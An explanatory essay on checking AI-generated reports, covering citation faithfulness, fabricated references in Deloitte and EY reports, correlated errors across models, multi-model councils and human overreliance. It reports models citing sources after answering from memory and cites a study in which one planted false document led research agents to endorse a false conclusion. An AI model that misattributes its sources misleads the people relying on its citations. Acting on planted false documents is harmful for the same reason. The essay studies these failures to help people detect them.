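A model may answer from memory and then cite whichever page seems to fit. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful only if the page supports the statement and also influenced it.

To test whether cited pages had influenced a model's answer, researchers took a phrase from the answer, added it to a page the model had seen but not cited, and asked the question again. Command R+, a 2024 model, cited the altered page for the same statement in up to 57% of cases.

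Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open-weight model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available. Citations switched to the altered text for about one claim in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, one in 11 on a third, and one in 35 on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model that other researchers had trained to search, using rewards for correct answers, did no better.

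Khan and Bhuyan admit that the model may have been following instructions, since the altered page now contained the words. They didn't check individual cases by hand to see how often this explained the result.

For most purposes, whether the cited page supports the 30% figure matters more to the manager than whether the assistant used the page. If the page establishes the figure, she can rely on it, much as a doctor can rely on a drug's labelling that played no part in an assistant's advice. Whether the assistant used the page becomes important if the page is later withdrawn, because an assistant that got the figure from memory might repeat it and find another page to cite.

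### Checking 5 citations out of 40

If each check takes four minutes, the manager needs 2 hours and 40 minutes for all 40 citations. She has 20 minutes, so she picks 5 at random. Suppose 8 of the 40 are unsupported. The first one she picks is sound with probability 32/40, the next with probability 31/39, and so on. The probability that all 5 are sound is

(32 × 31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.31,

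so she finds at least one bad citation about 69% of the time. If only 2 of the 40 are unsupported, the same calculation gives about 24%.

| Citations checked | Chance of finding a bad one if 8 are unsupported | If 2 are unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 24% |
| 10 | 92% | 44% |
| 20 | over 99% | 76% |

She would have to check 27 citations for a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 2 bad ones. A short spot check therefore usually exposes a careless report, but 5 sound citations don't show that the other 35 are sound. If she finds a bad one, she should keep checking, because one bad citation in 5 is quite possible whether the report contains 4 or 15.

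Random sampling also doesn't account for how much each claim matters. If the recommendation depends on the 30% figure, 5 random checks have only a 1 in 8 chance of including it. She should check the citation for that figure first and sample from the rest.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. It had agreed to pay Deloitte A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review attributed a book to his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford that seemed to be outside her field. The book didn't exist. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that he found up to 20 errors, including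 a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

In the corrected version of its report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reference list shrank from 141 works to 127, according to Jacobs in *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes in government report, offers partial refund*. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, which Infobae puts at A$98,000. Deloitte did not say that AI had caused the errors. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

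Basic checks would have caught the invented material. A library catalogue would have shown that the book didn't exist, and a search of the judgment would have shown that the judge never wrote those words. If 14 of the 141 references were invented, looking up 5 at random would have had about a 41% chance of exposing at least one, and looking up 20 about a 90% chance. For a report at that price, someone could have looked up all 141.

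But such checks wouldn't have shown whether the report's claims came from evidence. In NDTV's *Deloitte To Repay Australian Government After AI Errors Found In Official Report*, Rudge pointed out that the corrected version sometimes replaced one invented reference with five or more new ones. This suggested to him that the original claim wasn't based on any particular source. Even if every new reference supported its claim, Deloitte would have found the evidence after reaching the conclusion.

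A later Deloitte report, on merging universities in Western Australia, also contained invented references, along with an addition error that no citation check would have found. According to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, the report listed costs of A$514 million and A$145 million but gave the total as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that the state demanded its A$166,000 back and suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months.

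### What perfect citations leave out

The sensor report's recommendation could be wrong even if all 40 citations work, are relevant, support the statements they are attached to and are the sources the assistant actually used. The report might cite six studies in which sensors reduced claims and omit four that found no effect.

*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of commercial research assistants, found that they gave one-sided answers to 55–95% of debate questions, depending on the assistant. GPT-5's research mode gave one-sided answers whether the question was framed for or against a position. The manager can look for this by asking again as if she expected sensors to fail, then comparing the two lists of sources.

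*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) proposes a more systematic audit. The audit estimates which conclusion each retrieved document supports, then corrects for the agent's tendency to read some documents rather than others. On questions from medical reviews, this brought the estimated balance of evidence 9% closer to that of all the retrieved documents. On searches by a public research agent, the improvement reached 60%. The audit requires records of how likely the agent was to select each document, which an ordinary customer won't have. It also can't account for studies that no search returned.

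The sources may also be poor. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added a single credible but false document to the material that research agents used. The share of reports endorsing the false conclusion rose from 0% to an average of 54.7%. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that agents often accept a fluent summary that answers the question directly instead of working it out from the underlying records.

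A withdrawn EY Canada report shows how a bad source can gain authority. The report cited a McKinsey study that didn't exist. GPTZero traced the citation to an obscure financial technology blog, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. If EY had cited the blog itself, the citation would have passed a check that the source supports the claim, because the blog made that claim.

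A report can cite good sources and still draw a bad inference from them. Suppose a careful study shows that customers who bought leak sensors made 30% fewer claims. Those customers may also look after their pipes, so giving everyone a free sensor might reduce claims by much less. If a sensor costs €60 and the average customer's water damage costs the insurer €100 a year, a 30% reduction repays the cost in two years and a 5% reduction in twelve. The recommendation depends on the reduction among customers who wouldn't have bought a sensor, which the study didn't measure.

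Citation recall doesn't measure whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence. Hirsch and colleagues' test doesn't require citations for conclusions and inferences drawn from earlier material in the report, which is reasonable because no outside page could support them. But this means a report could have perfect citation recall and still make an unjustified recommendation.

### Automatic citation checkers

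Software can test links cheaply and reliably, and every organisation that publishes cited reports should use it. Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic judge agreed with the final human labels on 76% of 50 sentences. It had to choose among six labels, so it may do better on simple yes-or-no judgements. Chaganti ran two automatic judges on 9,226 cited claims. They found support for 51% and 52% of the claims, but agreed with each other on only 74.9%. The overall rates might be roughly right, but nobody had compared either judge with human readers on those claims.

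A checker that makes many errors can still save time. Suppose one correctly classifies 75% of supported citations and 75% of unsupported ones. In a report with 40 citations, 8 of them unsupported, it flags 6 of the 8 along with 8 of the 32 supported ones. The manager opens the 14 flagged pages, which takes 56 minutes, and finds 6 unsupported citations. If she had opened 14 pages at random, she would have found about 3. But 2 of the 26 citations that passed are also unsupported, so a pass doesn't prove that a citation is supported.

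Letting software repair the report is riskier, because the repaired report may cover less of the evidence. When Chaganti had a program remove unsupported claims, the share of cited claims with support rose from 44% to 69%, but the share of the listed papers that the report cited fell from 39% to 27%. If the provider uses the same checker to repair reports and to score them, the score will also be too high. Chaganti avoided this by grading the repairs with a separate model, and a customer comparing research assistants should ask whether the provider did the same.

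## Asking several models and showing where they disagree

The manager could test the recommendation to give every customer a leak sensor by putting the same question to other models and comparing their conclusions. Checking citations wouldn't show whether the recommendation is right. The comparison requires no access to any model's internals, and several products now do it automatically. As with the insurer's second model, what she can conclude when the models agree depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

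### Three kinds of disagreement

The cheapest method is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. The software picks each word partly by chance, so the answers can differ. If the claims assistant answers "not covered" in 6 runs out of 10, it gives that answer only slightly more often than not, which a handler who saw only one run would not know. But all ten runs use the same model, so an error learned in training can produce the same wrong answer every time.

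Disagreement between models from different providers shows that the answer depends on which one the insurer happened to buy. It may also reveal something that one model noticed and another missed. But every model will repeat a mistake that comes from the file. If the filing system leaves out the homeowner's list of add-ons, three models from three companies may all refuse the claim.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give the same person different results. Suppose a provider trains two life insurance pricing models on the same records, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. Each puts 10 of 100 applicants in the wrong price band, but only 4 of those applicants are the same people. If there are two bands, the models disagree about 12 people, because each misplaces 6 whom the other places correctly. If the 44-year-old applicant is one of the 12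 and the first model puts her in the higher band, the insurer can't justify her premium by pointing to that model's test results, because the second model did just as well and would have put her in the lower band.

The provider normally supplies only one of the models, so neither the underwriter nor the applicant learns that the applicant's premium depended on an arbitrary choice of model. An insurer could ask the provider how many applicants change bands between equally accurate models, and have an underwriter assess those applicants without seeing the score.

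Differences between models can also protect people. If every employer uses the same model, a candidate it wrongly rejects will be rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulates a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since every firm was filling the same job. But Amina would gain less than she might hope from applying to 20 banks that use different models.

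### Three models that are each right 90% of the time

Suppose the insurer asks three models the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions about cover, and each model is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 729 questions (0.9³ × 1,000) and all three will be wrong on about one (0.1³ × 1,000). About 1 in 730 unanimous answers, or 0.14%, will therefore be wrong.

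Now suppose that all three models get the same 60 of the 1,000 questions wrong, and that their other errors are independent. Each model still makes 100 errors, so it gets 40 of the other 940 questions wrong, or about 4.3%. All three are right on about 825 questions (940 × 0.957³) and wrong on 60, so a unanimous answer is now wrong about 6.8% of the time (60/885).

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | 60 questions defeat all three |
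|---|---|---|
| All three right | 729 | 825 |
| All three wrong | 1 | 60 |
| Models split 2–1 | 270 | 115 |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.14% | 6.8% |
| Errors by any one model that a split reveals | 99 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Wrong majority answers | 28 | 65 |

The models agree on more questions in the second case, 885 instead of 730, but their agreement is worth much less. An insurer that knew only the agreement rate might easily draw the wrong conclusion.

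Three models are still better than one in the second case, because the majority answer is wrong 65 times and a single model is wrong 100 times. But if the insurer already follows the majority, it gains little by having handlers check the 115 split files, because the majority is wrong in only 5 of them. The other 60 errors are in files where all three models agreed. Handlers would find more errors, about 8, in 115 unanimous files picked at random. The example exaggerates this effect by assuming that all three models always get the hard questions wrong, when in practice some of those questions would cause a split. Even so, an insurer that checks only the splits will never find out how many errors the models share.

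*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses a formula from Kohli to calculate how many independent votes a group of models is worth. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of φ, the models are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) votes. In the second case φ is about 0.574, so the three models are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.574), or about 1.4 votes. Nine such models would be worth about 1.6, and adding more could never raise the total above 1/0.574, or about 1.7. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves more generally that adding models stops making the vote more reliable if the correlation persists. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found this problem in a panel of language models that graded other models' work, and established methods of combining the votes couldn't make up the loss.

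### Asking one model fifty times

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether a model is more likely to be right when it gives the same answer repeatedly. Fifty-three people on a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times, collecting 265,000 answers. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each.

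On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The model's most common answer was wrong in 52% of all cases, so high agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. When it reasoned step by step, its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time.

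These models date from 2025 and lack the built-in reasoning of newer ones, and an insurer's questions would mostly be easier. Ding also ran a small check on newer Claude models, with ten runs per question. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least 8 of the 10 runs on 88% of the science questions, and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent on fewer questions, but was wrong on only 20% of them. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that the model whose answers vary least is the most reliable.

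Repeated answers are more useful for saving money. Ding simulated stopping once the answers had settled, which took an average of 19.8 runs instead of 50 without making the majority answer less accurate.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues studied shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They used 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Helm, a public leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions on another run by HuggingFace. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to the questions both got wrong.

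| | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but choosing models from different companies didn't guarantee different mistakes. On Helm, a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. According to the regression for Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would share about 74% of their wrong answers. The three best models on the market may therefore give a deployer less independent answers than three average ones.

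These percentages don't apply directly to the three-model example. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant figure is how often both are wrong. The random baseline is also too low, because some wrong options are plausible enough that even models developed separately may both choose them.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten sets of questions. Its measure takes into account both how often two models err together and whether they choose the same wrong answer. Two models may choose the same tempting wrong answer by chance, so the paper used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how much agreement to expect by chance.

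Tieman and Markou also tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together, using only the models' answers to unrelated open-ended questions. They measured the distance between answers with a file compressor, which can shrink two texts more by processing them together if the texts share patterns. Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 units separately and 150 units together. Their distance is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42. If they shared fewer patterns and compressed to 210 units together, the distance would be 0.92. Tieman and Markou then adjusted the distances for how often each character appears, so that the measure would reflect the order of the text.

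Pairs of models whose writing was further apart on the compression test shared fewer failures. Agreement on errors beyond chance, which has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.167 in the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 in the least similar. Comparing the meanings of the texts barely predicted shared failures. A deployer could use the compression test on closed models, since it needs only their outputs. But it is a weak guide to any particular pair (the rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and meaning), and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

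When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

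Manrique and colleagues are only partly right that majority voting doesn't help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and did much better than their average of about 0.75; the weakest model scored 0.577. Voting would help a law firm that doesn't know which model to choose. But a firm that can test the models on 300 questions would do better to use the best one, because an equal vote lets weak models outvote strong ones.

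They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group collectively "knows" the answer. But with four options, 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the figure isn't evidence of hidden knowledge. A lawyer who saw all 15 answers would usually have the right one in front of her, but it is also among the four options, so its presence doesn't help her choose.

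Complete agreement was more informative. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5, so a unanimous answer was right at least 95% of the time. Some of the 5 were unfair, such as one about a document that nobody had given the models. But the models all agreed on only about a third of the questions, presumably the easiest ones.

The best evidence for consulting other models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). One model wrote 12 candidate answers to each question, and the experiment compared ways of choosing among them. Choosing by agreement across several models beat choosing the first model's most common answer on all seven sets of questions, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to less correlated errors. This fits the other results, since different models make many of the same mistakes, but one model's answers are all subject to the same misconceptions.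 On the set with the largest gain, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 56.7%, so 43.3% of the chosen answers were still wrong.

### Model councils

Perplexity, an AI search company, sells this kind of comparison as Model Council. It launched the feature on 5 February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 in CIOL's example, answer the user's question at the same time. A separate model then reviews their answers, resolves conflicts "where possible" and writes a single answer that shows where the three agree and differ. Users can also read each model's full response.

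The way the models' answers are combined determines how much disagreement the reader notices. Suppose two models answer that clause 4.2 excludes the kitchen floor, and a third answers that the homeowner may have an add-on that restores cover. The combined answer could begin: "Two models would refuse the claim, but one points out that nobody has checked the add-ons." The claims handler would then know what to look up. It could instead read: "The models agree that clause 4.2 excludes gradual seepage, so the claim isn't covered." The first half of that sentence might be true, since the third model never disputed the clause, but the sentence leaves out the possible add-on.

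The model that combines the answers may also share the majority's mistake. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark others, it gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. It also marked down models more accurate than itself, because it couldn't recognise a right answer to a question it got wrong. A combining model with the same weakness would remove dissent when the dissenting model was right and the other models were wrong.

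The insurer can reduce this risk by having each model separately list its answer, the clause it cites and any missing documents, and by showing the three lists next to the combined answer. The handler would then see the 2–1 split even if the combined answer did not show it.

*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, describes both approaches in the company's research assistant, Researcher. In Council, a model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI each write a complete report, and a third model summarises where they agree, where they diverge and what each adds. In Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it. The user gets only the improved report and can't see what the reviewer objected to.

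Critique, the default, improved on a single model for factual accuracy, depth and presentation in Microsoft's tests, so it may be worth hiding the disagreement to get a better report. But the judge in those tests was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and OpenAI also supplies models for Critique. Kim and colleagues found that judges can overrate models from their own provider, so some of the improvement may not be real. A manager who has to defend the sensor recommendation would probably learn more from Council, because two reports that disagree about the 30% figure would show her where the recommendation is weak.

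In *Why consensus is not verification*, Engelland (2026) describes Model Council as treating agreement as a sign of confidence and divergence as a reason to slow down. Slowing down when models diverge is sound advice. Engelland warns that models often share blind spots, yet later tells executives that "when the AI advisors agree, that's your green light". In the three-model example, following that advice would mean accepting 60 of the 65 wrong majority answers, because all three models agree on them.

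### MEDLEY

*Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) proposes a system for doctors that keeps dissenting answers instead of merging them. Several models first assess the same patient independently. Software then groups their diagnoses and attaches available information about each model, such as where its training data came from. The doctor sees the consensus along with the alternatives. In the demonstration, a diagnosis was *primary* if at least 30% of models suggested it, *alternative* if 10% to 29% did and *minority* if fewer did. With 30 models, a minority diagnosis would come from one or two.

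In one invented case, a 45-year-old man of Middle Eastern origin has chest pain, fatigue and intermittent fever. Four models suggest viral myocarditis, pericarditis, an anxiety disorder and Familial Mediterranean Fever, an inherited disease. A system that reported only the common theme would show the doctor inflammation around the heart. MEDLEY would also show her Familial Mediterranean Fever, for which she could order a genetic test.

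This is a good use of disagreement because the doctor can investigate the dissenting answer. It also suits medicine, where missing a rare disease can be much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. But it can produce too many suggestions. In a kidney disease case, the demonstration produced 58 alternatives, some of them implausible.

To avoid overwhelming the doctor, MEDLEY would normally show only the consensus and an indicator of uncertainty. She would have to open the other diagnoses herself, as Abtahi explains in Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026). Routine cases with high consensus would get a simpler display. That is sensible only if high consensus usually means that the models are right, and the demonstration's own results raise doubts about this. It used more than 30 language models on 12 invented cases, including these:

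| Title of the case | Primary diagnosis | Models in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcoidosis | Congestive heart failure | 95% |
| Behçet's disease | Deep vein thrombosis | 95% |
| Wilson's disease | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 90% |
| Haemochromatosis | Atrial fibrillation | 85% |
| Autoimmune encephalitis | Anaemia from G6PD deficiency | 85% |
| Familial Mediterranean Fever | Familial Mediterranean Fever | 63% |
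| IgA nephropathy | IgA nephropathy | 53% |
| Dementia with Lewy bodies | Dementia with Lewy bodies | 48% |

In all five cases where at least 85% of the models agreed, their shared answer differed from the condition in the case's title. The results table lists these only as cases of strong consensus. Some of the mismatches may be harmless. Sarcoidosis can cause heart failure, for example, so the models may have named the immediate problem instead of the underlying disease. It is harder to explain why 90% of the models chose post-traumatic stress disorder in a case titled Wilson's disease, a disorder of copper metabolism. If the titles are the intended diagnoses, the simpler display would have hidden the alternatives in the cases where the doctor most needed them.

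The notes on each model's origin may not help her much either. Abtahi and colleagues report that European models mentioned Familial Mediterranean Fever an average of 2.0 times each, compared with 5.6 for American models, though one might expect European models to be better at recognising it. They suggest that the choice of training data matters more than where a model comes from.

Abtahi argues in the interview that agreement between independent models with different training backgrounds is meaningful evidence. That is true if the models are independent, but 65% of the models in the demonstration were American, and models from different companies often share errors. He and his colleagues say they haven't validated MEDLEY clinically, and they call for studies comparing doctors who use it with doctors who use one model or none.

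### Disagreement about wording and values

Some disagreement comes from how the user asks the question. Ding reordered the answer options of 48 science questions, which shouldn't affect the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content across the different orders in only 35% of cases, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1. So part of the apparent confidence in an answer was a preference for certain positions in the list.

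The insurer can test for this by asking the same model the same question in several ways. If "Is this claim covered?" and "Should we refuse this claim?" produce conflicting answers, comparing three providers' models won't reveal much until the insurer has fixed the wording. Two models may also disagree simply because one took "water damage" to include the floor and the other considered only the pipe.

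Other questions have no single right answer, and a majority vote would make them look like questions of fact. When the MEDLEY models recommended treatment for a homeless patient with psychosis, they split 27 to 26 between aggressive and conservative approaches. Asking more models wouldn't settle this, because the choice depends partly on how much risk the patient is willing to accept. In the Colombian benchmark, every model was marked wrong on a question about when the criminal law begins to protect life, a point on which legal scholars disagree.

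Amina's recruiter may face a milder version of this problem. If one model scores her 62 because it gives more weight to qualifications and another scores her 74 because it gives more weight to experience, the bank has to decide which it wants in a payroll analyst. Averaging the scores to 68 would put her below the shortlist threshold without anyone having made that decision.

Disagreement is most useful when it leads to something the deployer can check. If one model cites the 2023 policy and another the 2025 edition, the handler can find out in a minute which one applies. If both have the same documents and reach different conclusions, she has to decide the claim herself.

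### What the comparison costs

Producing three answers and a combined version takes at least four model calls, and long research reports make each call expensive. Each extra provider may also receive the customer's file. Microsoft requires an organization's administrator to allow Anthropic's models before staff can select them, so an insurer may need to review its data protection arrangements before getting a second model's answer.

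Staff time will often cost more than the models. If a handler needs 20 minutes to resolve a split, the 115 splits in the correlated example take about 38 hours. In that time, an insurer that had been using one model would correct 40 errors, while one that already followed the majority would correct only 5. Both counts assume that the handler always decides correctly, but experiments on people given second opinions show that this is too optimistic.

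Before paying for a council, an insurer should take 1,000 old claims whose correct outcomes it has established independently and count how often all three models are wrong together. If that happens 60 times, it should treat a unanimous answer as only slightly more reliable than a single model's. If it happens 5 times, unanimous answers are wrong less than 1% of the time, and handlers can reasonably spend most of their effort on claims where the models disagree. The insurer would have to repeat the count whenever it replaced a model, even with a more accurate one, because the most accurate models tend to share the most errors.

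## What people do when shown reasoning, sources and disagreement

When three models disagree about a claim, the insurer benefits only if the handler resolves the disagreement correctly. Similarly, a reasoning trace or citation helps catch an error only if somebody reads it and draws the right conclusion. Several teams have tested whether people do this by showing them an AI system's answers with different supporting material and counting how often they accepted the wrong ones. Most participants were paid online volunteers.

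### How to measure reliance

An experimenter who knows the right answers can measure overreliance and underreliance separately. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, express overreliance as a share of the system's wrong answers and underreliance as a share of its right ones. If the system is right with probability *p*, overreliance is *O* and underreliance is *U*, the person's own accuracy is

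*p*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *O*).

Suppose handlers accept 80% of the assistant's right refusals and 60% of its wrong ones, and a new screen with a fluent explanation raises both figures by 10 points. The handlers now agree with the assistant more, and would probably say they trust it more, but they are no better at telling right refusals from wrong ones. If half the refusals are wrong, their accuracy stays at 60%. If only 10% are wrong, it rises from 76% to 84%, because most of the additional refusals they accept are right. Even then, the insurer would be right more often, 90% of the time, if it sent out every refusal unread.

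A display therefore helps people judge only if it widens the gap between the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept. In the example, the gap stays at 20 points. A questionnaire about trust would not measure this gap.

### Knowing something the AI doesn't

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, and participants could learn from 10 past decisions. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and decided again, earning 7.5 cents for each correct decision. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a short piece of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version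 with three lines of argument.

After 20 candidates, participants also began to see a personality-fit score, which counted for more than either of the other two scores. The model never received this score, and the researchers told participants so. This put participants in the position of a handler who has the homeowner's list of add-ons when the assistant does not.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
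|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, before the extra score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, with the extra score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy with the extra score (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

All three groups used the extra score well, but those who saw reasoning departed from the AI less often and gained less accuracy. The effect is modest, at four points, or less than one extra agreement in 20 decisions. The smaller gain may also partly come from a higher starting point, since Chen and colleagues report that reasoning slightly improved accuracy in the first phase, when the AI was better at judging the shared information. The difference in gains therefore probably overstates how much worse the final decisions were.

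The result is still awkward for anyone designing a review process, because the study had already taken the sensible precautions of making participants commit to a decision before seeing the AI's and telling them exactly what the AI lacked. Shortening the reasoning made no detectable difference.

### Traces, summaries and the case against an answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five displays, with 25 people in each group. The participants were high school graduates, also from Prolific, and the questions came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could not solve such a question but could follow an argument about it. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

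| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer, and accepted right answers much more often. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The results for the one-sided argument fit that conclusion slightly better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by four points, but it raised acceptance of right answers by more.

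Acceptance of wrong answers fell most when people saw arguments for and against, from 54.2% to 46.9%. This is promising, and an insurer could easily ask its assistant for the best case against each refusal. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the fall is about the size of its standard error. The rise in acceptance of right answers when people saw a trace is about twice its standard error. The summary, which is closest to what customers of closed models get, scored between the bare answer and the full trace, but the experiment is too small to show that a summary is worse than a trace.

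Participants' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They called the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, even though another model had written it after the answer was given. They said the same of the trace 56.5% of the time. When they found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful.

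### The errors that readers miss

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws people notice in a model's reasoning. They recruited 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another website for paid online tasks. Each worker saw one picture and description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. In some cases the researchers had removed a necessary step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Each worker said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

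| Reasoning shown | Workers who reported an error | Workers who missed the error and gave high agreement or trust |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 14.5% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 13.0% |

When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of workers still reported an error, and removing a step raised that rate by only 24 points. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. But omissions are also inherently harder to see than contradictions, which a reader can find by comparing two sentences. A handler reading about seepage, for example, sees no mention of the missing add-ons.

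Workers who missed a planted error trusted the system nearly as much as those who had read sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23 on a seven-point scale). Those who spotted one rated their trust at 1.99. People can therefore adjust their trust sensibly once they see a flaw, but these workers had been asked to look for one, and a handler working through a queue of claims is not.

Six AI models that looked for the same errors also found omissions hardest to detect, catching between 30% and 68% of them. In a further test, telling a model specifically to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound reasoning. Omissions were also the most common error in the models' own unedited reasoning.

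Workers were also less likely to report an error when the reasoning sounded confident. When it used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% reported one, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Agreement and trust barely changed, so an insurer that surveyed its handlers about trust would not notice that confident wording had made them less likely to report errors.

### Sources and contradictions

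Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025; not the team that counted correlated errors) tested the effect of links to sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 American adults on Prolific eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half the participants had answered any given question correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

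The first two columns of figures are the researchers' results. The other two are calculated from those results with the accuracy formula, and the last assumes that people would still treat right and wrong answers as they did if Theta were right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | People's accuracy if Theta is right 50% of the time | If Theta is right 90% of the time |
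|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

(With no support, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions with surprising answers.)

Showing sources alone reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation undid most of that benefit. Sources alone give the highest accuracy only if the assistant is right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, showing both gives the highest accuracy because people accept more right answers. But if the assistant is right 90% of the time, people who know this little about the subject would be more accurate accepting every answer than judging for themselves with any of these displays.

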